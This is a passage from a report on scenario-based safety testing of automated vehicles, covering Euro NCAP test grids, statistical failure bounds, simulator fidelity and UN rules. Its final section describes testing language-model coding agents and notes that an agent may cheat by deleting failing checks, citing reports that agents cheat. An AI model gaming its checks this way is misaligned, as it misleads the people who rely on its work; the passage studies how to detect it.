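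Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, go further and argue that replaying recorded drives is no better than random testing. They say one test is better than another only if it is based on a hypothesis about possible faults. Boundary values are good tests, for example, because programs have often failed there. A recorded drive that challenged one vehicle comes with no such hypothesis about the next vehicle, so before running it the tester has no reason to prefer it to a random case.

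They answer the objection that a replay in which the car no longer changes lanes still checks that the car is right to stay where it is. Countless other situations would check the same thing, they argue, and there is no particular reason to use this one.

The argument is convincing about what a manufacturer can claim to a regulator, but it seems too strong as a prediction of which tests will find faults. The test found for system B left system A a margin of only 2.6 m, whereas many starting positions drawn at random from a 500 m range would leave the cars far apart. Similar vehicles share much of their physics and often their software, so a test that was hard for one is likely to be fairly hard for the other.

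Pretschner and colleagues think recordings are most useful for checking the list of scenario types and finding which parameters matter, such as whether the road is wet. Used this way, recordings help the tester decide what to vary rather than supplying the rows of the test table.

### Tests that manufacturers know in advance

Safety ratings and approval rules usually publish their tests, so manufacturers can develop a car with the table in front of them. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which the European crash-test programme uses to rate emergency braking, sets out a grid for each type of situation. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) covers driver assistance, including adaptive cruise control, and contains a cut-in test. Typical speeds are:

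| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Step | Other road user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h | 10 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Slower car ahead | 30–130 km/h | 10 km/h | 20–70 km/h |
| Turning across an oncoming car | 10–25 km/h | 5 km/h | 30, 45, 60 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing from the near side | 10–60 km/h | 10 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Car cutting in (cruise control) | 50 and 120 km/h | two rows only | 10 and 70 km/h |

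Most of the emergency braking grids also vary where the front of the car would strike the other road user. The grid for the crossing adult uses five such positions, so it has 6 × 5 = 30 cells by day and another 30 at night.

The laboratory doesn't run all of them. For emergency braking, it works as follows:

1. Before testing, the manufacturer predicts the car's result in every cell, as a colour from green (usually no collision) to red.
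2. Euro NCAP randomly selects three to five cells from the standard part of each grid and two from the extended part, leaving out those predicted red.
3. It also selects a variation at random, such as a pedestrian who walks up to 3 km/h faster, and applies it to the standard tests if the manufacturer has claimed that the car can handle it.
4. If a car does worse than predicted in a test without a variation, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.
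5. Missed predictions lower the score. If the manufacturer gave no evidence for its predictions and the car meets two out of three, it keeps 67% of the points for the standard part. If it meets only one, it gets none.

Suppose a car falls short of its prediction in 3 of the 30 daytime cells for the crossing adult. Five tests drawn at random from all 30 cells would have a 43% chance of including at least one of those three. Because the manufacturer doesn't know which cells will be tested, it has to make the car work in all of them. Random selection doesn't prevent it from tuning the car to the grid, though, because it knows what all 30 cells are. A failure at 35 km/h, halfway between two tested speeds, would probably go unnoticed.

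The variations cover some of the conditions between the table's cells, but they account for only 10% of the points, and the manufacturer knows them too. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists nine kinds of clutter for an adult crossing from the near side, including a rubbish bin, parked bicycles and four bollards, with their distances from the pedestrian's path. For rain and fog, the manufacturer submits data from real driving. The track tests take place in dry conditions, so the version of the cut-in defect that needs rain would not appear in them.

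The published cut-in test has two rows, and the laboratory runs both. In the first, a car at 10 km/h moves in front of the tested car, which is travelling at 50 km/h, timed so that they would touch as the lane change ends. In the second, the speeds are 70 and 120 km/h, and the cars would be 1.5 s from a collision when the lane change ends. Given the length of each lane change, the gap when the sideways movement begins is about 58 m in the first row and 64 m in the second, if the tested car hasn't braked. A car whose sensor handover is slow only at starting gaps of 22 to 25 m, or 28 to 31 m, would pass both.

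Euro NCAP uses a more adaptive rule when it tests cruise control against a stationary car at 60 to 130 km/h. The laboratory tests the highest speed at which the manufacturer predicted full avoidance, the highest at which it predicted partial success, and one random speed. If the car does not perform as predicted, the laboratory tests neighbouring speeds until the results match the predictions. This concentrates the tests near each car's own limit, so the speeds tested from the same grid vary by car.

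Government rules can leave the exact test values open. Under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, the technical service that carries out the approval tests selects the specific test parameters. The European Commission's *UN R152* (2022), a since-superseded proposal on the UN rule for emergency braking in cars (No. 152), sought to clarify that testers may use any other speed within the prescribed range. It would also have let them check that a manufacturer does not switch the system off or unreasonably change its behaviour in other conditions. The US emergency braking standard, FMVSS No. 127, as issued in 2024, also defines ranges, such as any speed from 10 to 80 km/h for tests with a stopped car ahead and no braking by the driver.

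### Whether cars do worse outside the published tests

There is good evidence that carmakers tune crash structures to the test. In 2016 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a test where the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. When it repeated the test on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for the top rating. The second test was a mirror image of the first, so it was no harder. The cars did worse because their designers had strengthened the side that the institute tested.

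For driving software, the case against reusing a fixed table rests more on incentives than on measurements. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports that Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, says manufacturers are tempted to optimise for the individual test points that earn stars. He wants testers to be free to choose any speed or configuration within a defined domain, and says the 2026 rules for active safety already move in this direction. The move is only partial, because under the protocol the laboratory still draws its emergency braking tests from a published grid.

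*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) states that repeated testing on a static set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. That is plausible, and it happened to the developers who moved the sensor handover, but the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect.

An assessor could measure tuning to a published table by comparing a car's results on published rows with its results on unpublished rows from the same ranges. The unpublished rows must lie between the published ones. If the published speeds stop at 80 km/h, a car may do worse at 90 km/h simply because the test is harder. Suppose a car fails 1 of 100 published rows and 10 of 100 unpublished rows of similar difficulty. Without tuning, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one comparison in a hundred, so it would be strong evidence of tuning.

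### What fixed rows are good for

Fixed rows are still useful for regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after every change, mainly to learn whether they have broken something that worked. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that a row is no longer the hardest case. The row at a gap of 30 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s was easy for both versions of the car, but the 8 m drop in its margin is the clearest sign of the new defect. Such a drop would be harder to notice if each version were tested on new random rows, because the margin also varies from row to row.

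Buyers and regulators need to test products on the same rows to compare them, but the ranking can depend on which rows they choose. In the lane-change experiment, system A is by far the worst on the test found for A. On the test found for C, C is the worst and A is almost level with B, which is sound. Comparing each system's own worst margin (−14.0 m for A, 2.8 m for B and −4.2 m for C) avoids this dependence on shared rows, but only if the search was equally thorough for all three. Otherwise, a manufacturer could improve its result by searching less.

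Published tests also give manufacturers legal certainty. A company that spends years developing a car needs to know what the car must do to gain approval, and it can't easily contest a failure if the authority set the requirement afterwards. This is a good reason to publish the ranges, the pass criterion and the rule for choosing tests, but a weaker reason to publish the exact rows, because a car that meets the requirement throughout the range should also pass at an unlisted speed such as 47 km/h.

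### A core, fresh cases and a withheld set

A tester can combine these advantages by dividing the table into a fixed core, cases regenerated for each version, and a set withheld from the developers.

The core holds the rows that exposed earlier failures, rows along the physical limit and a few easy ones. For the cut-in, it could include the 14 rows near the limit, the row at 22.5 m and 10 m/s that exposed the original defect, and some rows with large gaps. The team reruns the core on every version and stores the margins as well as the verdicts. It also checks that each row still triggers the manoeuvre it was meant to test. If the car no longer changes lanes in a lane-change test, the team should record "not triggered" instead of a pass and look for a new row that triggers a lane change.

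Testers can regenerate cases for each version by choosing new values from the same logical scenarios. For the cut-in, they could regenerate the eight tests spaced just under 3 m apart along the limit. If a defect's band is only 1.5 m wide, eight fixed rows will either hit it every time or miss it every time. If the tester shifts all eight by a new random amount for each version, the chance of hitting the band is about 50% per version and 94% for at least one hit over four versions.

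With many parameters, the tester needs a search that adapts to the system. Norden and colleagues use one that starts from random traffic situations. In each round, it discards the safest ones, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones and varies the copies slightly. The method also estimates how often failures occur. If a tenth of the situations survive each round and the search reaches an accident after four rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The team can repeat the search after each update. It should save the values and random seeds of all failures so that developers can reproduce them, and add the most informative failures to the core.

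Someone other than the developers has to choose and keep the withheld set. It should cover the published ranges, so that any failure violates a requirement the manufacturer already knew about. A track budget allows too few random rows to reliably find a narrow strip of failures, so some rows should be placed near the limit and the rest at random.

Developers need the details of a failure to fix the car, but once they have them, the withheld row is no longer an unseen test. The keeper should then release the failed row, move it to the core and replace it with a new one from the same region. Even pass/fail results alone reveal information about the withheld rows if developers can submit version after version and keep the one that passes. The keeper should therefore limit the number of attempts, record them all, and replace part of the set at each release, even if every row passed.

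## What a passed test campaign guarantees

Suppose the next version of the cut-in car passes every test in the fixed core, the fresh cases and the withheld set. How much the manufacturer can claim depends on how the testers chose the cases and what else they know about the car.

| Claim | What it needs besides the passes |
| --- | --- |
| These rows passed | Correct records, and repeated runs if results can vary |
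| The system fails in less than a stated share of cases | Independent tests drawn at random from the operational profile |
| The system passes every case in the range | A full test of a finite set of cases, or a proven rule that extends each pass to untested cases |
| The system is safe in use | A low enough failure share or a proof, plus a valid simulator, a right oracle, a correct operational profile and an unchanged system |

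Passing every case is a stronger claim than a low failure share, because it means the share is zero. But either claim can be true in a simulator without being true on the road.

### Passing every case

A tester can sometimes run every possible case. Suppose the car's software receives the gap in whole centimetres and the speed difference in whole centimetres per second. The rectangle then contains 5,001 × 1,501 combinations, or about 7.5 million. At one second per run, a hundred computers can run them all in less than a day. This would find the handover defect without any assumption about neighbouring cases. The tester would still be assuming that nothing else, such as rain or the sensor readings from the second before, affects the result. Adding one more quantity with 1,000 values would increase the running time on the same computers to more than two years.

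When there are too many cases to run, the tester needs a proof that a few of them represent the rest. The Lipschitz rule is one such proof, but it fails for the defective car. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) propose another for individual software modules. They call a set of tests complete if every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one.

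The example is the controller of an autonomous freight train, which receives positions and speeds as continuous values but has only three outputs: accelerate, coast or brake. A program uses a model of the correct behaviour to work out classes of inputs that the controller should treat alike. It then generates sequences of these classes that would expose any deviation from the model, and picks concrete values for each class.

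The guarantee depends on assumptions about the faults, typically a maximum number of internal states and a list of ways the conditions in the code could be wrong. Eder and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical software have the source code, so they can check these assumptions by analysing it. If the cut-in car's code contained the condition "gap at least 22 m and less than 25 m", such an analysis would find it, but it would miss a delay caused by the hardware or by a neural network whose correct behaviour nobody can write down as a model. Eder and colleagues therefore add tests of the whole system in simulation and on the real vehicle.

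*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar rule without proving it. The paper proposes a test that resembles a driving licence exam. Its cut-in scenario has the same two parameters as the example here, and the other car also keeps a constant speed. The paper assumes that a car that passes one case will, with high probability, pass all cases within a certain distance of it. That distance is 1 divided by the risk of the case, so a pass covers a larger area around an easy case than around a hard one. The paper then calculates a confidence level for the whole scenario from the assumed failure probabilities in these areas.

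This places many tests close to the limit, where the handover defect lies, so they would probably find the defect. The confidence level still depends on the assumed distances being right, which the passes do not confirm. Liu and colleagues also skip cases that require little or no action from the car. At a gap of 50 m and a speed difference of 5 m/s, braking at 0.3 m/s² is enough, so the exam might miss an isolated failure there. This omission is a concern because the paper cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A second test in the proposal, which uses simulated traffic, could catch some of these failures.

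### The zero-failure bound

Without a proof, a tester can still limit how often the system fails. Let θ be the probability that the system fails in a case drawn at random from real use. The chance that it passes n independent random cases is

(1 − θ)ⁿ.

If θ is large, a clean campaign would be a surprising piece of luck. The tester can reject every value of θ for which the chance of a clean campaign is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

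θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n random tests without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

| Random tests, all passed | Failure probability is below |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | 15% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

If cut-ins are spread evenly over the rectangle, the original defect causes an avoidable crash in 1.07% of them, so 280 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. The number of tests needed depends on the operational profile. If 4% of real cut-ins fell in the strip, 74 tests would be enough, but if only 0.1% did, the tester would need about 3,000. Random tests therefore find a defect sooner the more often it causes failures in use.

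The 95% confidence level describes the test method, not this particular car. At most 5% of systems worse than the bound would pass such a campaign. The probability that this car is worse than the bound after passing also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

Passing the 18 rows of the original table gives no such bound, not even the 15% that 18 random tests would give. The formula depends on the chance that a bad system passes, and when the rows are chosen rather than drawn at random, that chance can be 100%. For example, a car could pass all 18 rows and still have an avoidable crash in every other combination where one was possible.

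Shifting the whole grid by one random amount helps little. If the failures lie at the same place in every cell, either every row hits them or every row misses them. In that worst case, 18 passes guarantee no more than one passed random test.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, includes the same calculation for test drives. Betschinske and colleagues give the required distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous events and 1 − α is the confidence. The standard's example is emergency braking for no reason, which must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the acceptable rate were once per million kilometres, the team would have to drive about 3 million km without any unwanted braking to reach 95% confidence.

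If the brake does trigger wrongly, the team can't just add tests until the result passes. Suppose a tester wants to show that a failure probability is below 1% and plans 300 tests with no failures allowed. One test fails, so the tester extends the campaign to 474, the right number for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1% can now pass in two ways. It has a 4.9% chance of passing the first 300 tests without a failure, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in those 300 and then passing the other 174. The error rate is therefore 7.5% instead of 5%, and it rises with each further extension. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures, or a valid rule for continuing, before the first test.

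The tests must also be independent and use the same version of the system. If a team runs 280 random cut-ins on one dry afternoon, it has sampled the weather only once.

### Combining scenario classes

A car meets more than cut-ins, and testers usually examine each type of situation separately. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show how to put the results together. They define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and the car fails in a share θᵢ of that class, then

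θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ.

Suppose an automated motorway function meets three classes of scenario. The team draws random cases within each class according to how often they occur, and all 5,000 tests pass.

| Class | Share of use | Tests | Bound for this class alone | Bound when all three must hold | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a slower car | 80% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.109% |
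| Cut-in | 19% | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.052% |
| Obstacle in the lane | 1% | 500 | 0.60% | 0.82% | 0.008% |
| Total | 100% | 5,000 | | | 0.17% |

The table has two columns of bounds because the chance of an error grows with the number of bounds. Each bound at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of three is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester divides the 5% by the number of classes. With k classes, each bound becomes ln(k/0.05)/n, which is about 4.1/n for three classes.

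A tester who needs only the total failure probability can get a tighter bound by making the number of tests in each class proportional to its share of use. Chen and Yu's result on proportional allocation then means that the simple bound of 3/n holds for the total, so 5,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.06% instead of 0.17%. However, only 50 of those tests would involve an obstacle, so the tester would know little about that class.

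The weights express how often a situation occurs, not how much harm it causes. The table allows one failure in every 122 encounters with an obstacle, and these failures add almost nothing to the total even if each one kills someone. Severe outcomes therefore need their own, stricter limits.

A class that nobody listed can weaken the guarantee more. If one real situation in a thousand belongs to none of the three classes, the car might fail in every such situation, which raises the bound on its failure rate from 0.17% to 0.27%. No number of further tests in the listed classes would bring the bound down to 0.1%.

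The same reasoning can convert failures per scenario into failures per hour. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that multiplies how often a trigger occurs by how often the system fails when it does. Suppose recorded traffic shows, with 97.5% confidence, that cut-ins occur at most twice per hour. If the car then passes 3,689 random cut-in tests without a failure, the tests show with the same confidence that it fails in at most 0.1% of cut-ins. Together, these results show with at least 95% confidence that the car has at most 0.002 cut-in failures per hour. The tester can measure the frequency on the road and the failures on a track or in a simulator, provided each estimate is valid for the car's real use.

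### Scenarios or miles

Driving a long way on public roads amounts to sampling scenarios at random from the operational profile. Testing by scenario class includes more scenarios from rare classes than random sampling would. Zhao and colleagues compared how safe a car would be after each kind of testing, assuming that developers fix every fault they find and add no new ones.

If a system has a single fault that causes a random scenario to fail with probability q, the fault remains after t random tests only if none of them triggered it, so the expected failure probability is then q(1 − q)ᵗ. When tests are allocated by class, the chance of missing the fault depends on how many tests its class gets. Suppose q is 0.1% and there are 1,000 tests, either drawn at random or split evenly among ten classes.

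| Share of use of the class with the fault | Failures within that class | Expected failure probability after random driving | After 100 tests in each class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 0.037% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.037% | 0.082% |

As with partition and random testing, neither method is always better. Zhao and colleagues also warn against counting the faults each method finds. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a dozen of these would improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

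### Minimum scenario sets

In 2026, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* combined coverage and statistics in one requirement. It defines a minimum scenario set as the smallest set that contains a covering array, boundary tests, tests for each malfunction, and a certain number of tests in every listed cell. To estimate the success rate in real use, the tester weights each result by how often the case occurs in reality, divided by how often it appears in the tests.

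The number of tests per cell comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

With this many independent tests, the measured success rate in a cell differs from the true one by at most ε, except with probability δ. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this comes to 738 tests per cell, or 13,284 for the 18 cells of the cut-in table.

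The paper states that this number is enough for every cell at once, but the formula covers only one cell. To cover K cells, the tester has to replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ). The 18 cells then need 1,316 tests each, or 23,688 in total. If the tester only wants to show that the failure rate in every cell is below 5%, and sees no failures, the zero-failure bound requires 115 tests per cell.

The paper's case study uses far fewer runs than the paper requires. It simulated a car approaching a truck that blocks a junction, with one run in each of 1,165 cells, and reports 100% coverage of the parameter space. At an error of 5 percentage points, the corrected formula would require about 2.5 million runs. With one run per cell, even the uncorrected formula allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so it provides no guarantee about any cell's success rate. The runs still served their main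 purpose of mapping where a car can steer around the truck and where it can only brake or crash.

### The limit on testing alone

Safety-critical systems need failure rates far below the ones in these examples. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The zero-failure bound gives the test time:

3/10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours without a failure.

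To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, one car would have to drive day and night for about 34,000 years without a failure. The 5,000 clean tests above provide far less evidence. If the car meets 20 scenarios an hour, a bound of 0.17% per scenario allows an average of one failure every 29 hours. The team would need 6 billion clean tests to meet that target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing of such software takes impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued similarly in *Validation of Ultra-high Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showing that if an assessor starts with no preference for any failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year of testing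 without failure is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the system's reliability over the next thousand years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

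Large fleets can now cover such distances much faster. According to The Korea Herald, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the International Energy Agency forecasts at least 700,000 robotaxis by 2035. If every car ran the same software for ten hours a day, a fleet of 8,000 would take about ten years to reach 300 million hours, and a fleet of 700,000 would take about six weeks.

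*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) objects that collecting enough of this evidence would mean running unverified systems among the public for a long time. It is also unclear whether the earlier hours still count after a software update. A company that updates its cars every month and starts again from zero would need over 400,000 cars driving nonstop to collect enough data before the next update.

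Sifakis goes further and calls a rate of 10⁻⁸ "currently impossible to achieve with AI components". The test arithmetic does not establish this, because a component could be that reliable even if testing could not demonstrate it. His reason is that people trust conventional systems because of properties they can prove, whereas a trained network's behaviour emerges from millions of parameters. He favours modular designs that combine networks with explicit reasoning. More of such a system could be proved correct, though the network that recognises pedestrians would still be hard to verify.

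His remark that today's AI agents offer only unreliable services, mostly in digital settings, is too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues note that Waymo was already carrying the public in ten US cities by early 2026. That is an achievement in the physical world, but it doesn't show a rate of 10⁻⁸ either.

### Using evidence from outside the campaign

The figure of 300 million hours applies to an assessor who knows nothing about the system beforehand. Assessors usually have other evidence, such as a careful design process or years of experience with a similar product. Bayesian methods can include this evidence, but the result depends on a full description of the assessor's prior beliefs, and that description is hard to justify.

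Conservative Bayesian inference needs only part of that description. The assessor states what the evidence supports and then calculates with the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement. Suppose the assessor has confidence φ that the failure rate is at most e, and wants to show that it is at most p. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly e and a bad one is only just worse than p. After n hours without a failure, the probability that the target is met is at least

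φ(1 − e)ⁿ / [φ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and prior evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹, the hours needed to be 95% sure are:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ | Hours without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

With a realistic campaign of 1 million hours, the assessor would need a prior confidence of 94.96%. The testing would then add almost nothing, and the claim would rest on the evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues regard finding and quantifying suitable prior evidence for automated vehicles as an open problem.

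### Making dangerous cases more frequent

Testers can also save time through importance sampling, which means making dangerous situations more common in the tests and correcting for it afterwards. If a case occurs with probability P in reality and Q in the tests, testers weight each failure in that case by P/Q. On average, the weighted failure rate equals the real one.

In the cut-in rectangle, a reaction time of 1.8 s instead of 1.0 s would cause extra crashes in a zone that covers about 10% of the area. If the tester draws half of the cases from that zone, each failure there counts as about 0.21 of a failure. The tester then has a 95% chance of finding the handover defect within 57 tests, compared with 280 under ordinary random testing.

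The gain depends on the tester suspecting the right zone. Cases outside the zone now appear less often than in reality, so each failure there counts as 1.8 failures. If all 280 tests pass, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, allowing for failures anywhere in the rectangle, rises from 1.1% to 1.9%. Importance sampling therefore measures the kinds of failure the tester expects well, but gives less protection against unexpected ones.

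Liu and colleagues use the method in their second test, which estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. At each moment, the software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. Because the tested car is a black box, the software estimates the danger from a model of human driving. It would therefore not specifically target a weakness that human drivers don't share, such as the sensor handover.

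The paper describes the resulting crash rate as unbiased, but this is true only for the simulated traffic. Simulated vehicles sometimes ignore one of their six nearest neighbours for a while, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the types of crash match accident statistics. The estimate for real roads is only as accurate as this model of human error.

### Splitting the system into parts

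Redundancy reduces the number of tests needed more than any of these methods. Suppose the car brakes if either of two channels detects an obstacle. If each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. About 37,000 tests of each channel without a miss would support that combined rate, instead of 300 million tests of the pair.

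The argument holds only if the two channels fail independently. Suppose rain disturbs both channels, so that the second misses one in 1,000 of the obstacles that the first has missed. The pair then misses one in 10 million, ten times as many as calculated. To rule this out by testing, the team would have to observe how often both fail together, which again requires hundreds of millions of tests. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several independently written versions of a program, because at such low failure rates nobody can establish by experiment that the versions fail independently.

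Proving individual parts correct avoids this problem for those parts. If the team has proved that the software always brakes in time once it receives a correct gap and speed, the statistical tests only have to measure how often those inputs are correct. This makes the tests simpler and the failures easier to interpret, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed if most of the risk lies in perception.

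Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing test driving, including Bayesian methods, redundancy and simulation. In what they call a subjective judgement, all ten had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Standards bodies seem to have accepted that they can't insist on the full distance. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that a system that drives itself under limited conditions needs about as much road testing as one that a driver constantly supervises. The usual calculation would give a far longer distance for the more automated system.

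### Whether the simulator counts

Most tests in a large campaign run in a simulator, so the bound they give applies to the simulated car. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check whether the bound also holds for the real car. By their definition, a simulator has risk estimation fidelity if the failure rate it produces differs from the real one by less than a tolerance ε, with confidence greater than 1 − α.

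In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the confidence is 95%, and a failure is a near miss:

| Step | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence that the difference is within tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| More simulated tests | same | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Better simulator | same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95% |

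More simulated tests reduce random error but not the simulator's bias, so the team eventually has to improve the model. The team then runs 50,000 scenarios and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulated rate, but given the tolerance of 2 percentage points, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

A simulator that lacks the defect can also pass this check. Suppose the car with the slow handover crashes in 5 of 500 real cut-ins, and a simulator that doesn't model the handover shows no crash in 2,000. The rates differ by 1 percentage point, and the same calculation gives 99% confidence that the difference is within tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two similar rates can result from very different failures, and that a small sample of real tests usually contains no rare failures. They also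 want evidence about the quality of the physical models. For the cut-in, comparing the safety margins row by row would reveal the missing handover much sooner than comparing crash rates.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The new UN rules for automated driving require proof from several kinds of evidence. Countries adopted them on 24 June 2026 under two treaties. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which does not oblige members to recognise one another's approvals.

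For members of the 1958 treaty, the rules are to become UN Regulation No. 185. They were not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the version for the 1998 treaty requires of manufacturers. They need a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles risks, and a safety case for the entire driving task. They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on the vehicles after deployment. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

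This mix suits the limits on testing. A manufacturer can't show by test drives before approval that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, so the authority has to rely partly on the design and the company's processes. Monitoring after approval then supplies the driving hours that no test campaign could. The weakness is that the public is exposed to an unmeasured risk until enough of those hours have been driven. Manufacturers can reduce this exposure by starting with small fleets and adding cars as the failure-free hours accumulate.

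Simulation can provide much of the evidence only if the authority knows what the simulator leaves out. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the cut-in car, that document should state whether the simulator models the switch between sensors. If the simulator doesn't, the authority can ask for track tests at the distances where the switch happens.

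## Test tables for agents built on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it also choose actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Testers describe the agent's test situations by categories such as task, role, temptation and tools, rather than by gaps and speed differences.

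Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of automated checks, and the agent is also able to edit those checks. It can fix the program, or it can cheat by deleting the check that fails. One row of a test table might be:

| Task | Role | Temptation | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| repair a program | junior developer | deadline in an hour | can edit all files, including the checks |

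The agent passes if the program works and the checks are unchanged.

Much of the reasoning about the cut-in table depends on numbers, so it doesn't apply to these agents. There is no halfway point between a deadline and a promised bonus, so the tester has no step size to halve. Without a distance between cases, the Lipschitz rule can't extend a pass to neighbouring ones. The tester also can't easily tell which of two cases is milder, except in a few ordered categories such as severity. Software can calculate a distance between two texts, but a small distance guarantees little, because texts with opposite meanings, such as "Do not delete the checks" and "Do delete the checks", can differ by one word.

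Cell coverage and t-way coverage can still be computed for agents built on language models, because they only count combinations of values. But they don't measure how much a cell contains, and for these agents every cell contains an unlimited number of texts.

### One wording per cell

To run the row above, a tester has to write the agent's instructions. Both "Fix the bug" and "Make the checks pass" would fit the same row, so the wording is a parameter that the table doesn't list and the tester fixes at a single value. If the agent cheats only when told to make the checks pass, a tester who writes "Fix the bug" will see it pass, just as the defective car passes at a gap of 20 m and crashes at 24 m.

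Changes in a prompt's formatting can greatly affect a language model's accuracy, even when they look irrelevant. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the content of test questions the same and varied only the formatting, such as spacing and separators. The accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model is small and old, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is for today's agents.

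Changes in a prompt's meaning can affect current agents too. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which measures how often agents cheat, says that adding an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep them from cheating. A table whose prompts all contain such an instruction would give little evidence of how agents behave when users leave it out.

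Results can vary even when the wording is identical, because a language model usually picks each word at random according to its calculated probabilities. The tester therefore has to decide whether to repeat one wording many times or try many wordings once. If the agent cheats in 1% of a cell's cases, it could be cheating 1% of the time under every wording, or every time under one wording in a hundred.

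| 299 runs | Chance of seeing a failure if every wording fails 1% of the time | Chance if 1% of wordings always fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random wording, repeated | 95% | 1% |
| 299 random wordings, once each | 95% | 95% |

Trying a new wording is always at least as good for finding a failure as repeating an old one, so the tester should repeat a wording mainly after it has failed, to learn whether the failure was a fluke.

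The same goes for estimating a failure rate. With m wordings and r runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

B/m + W/(m × r),

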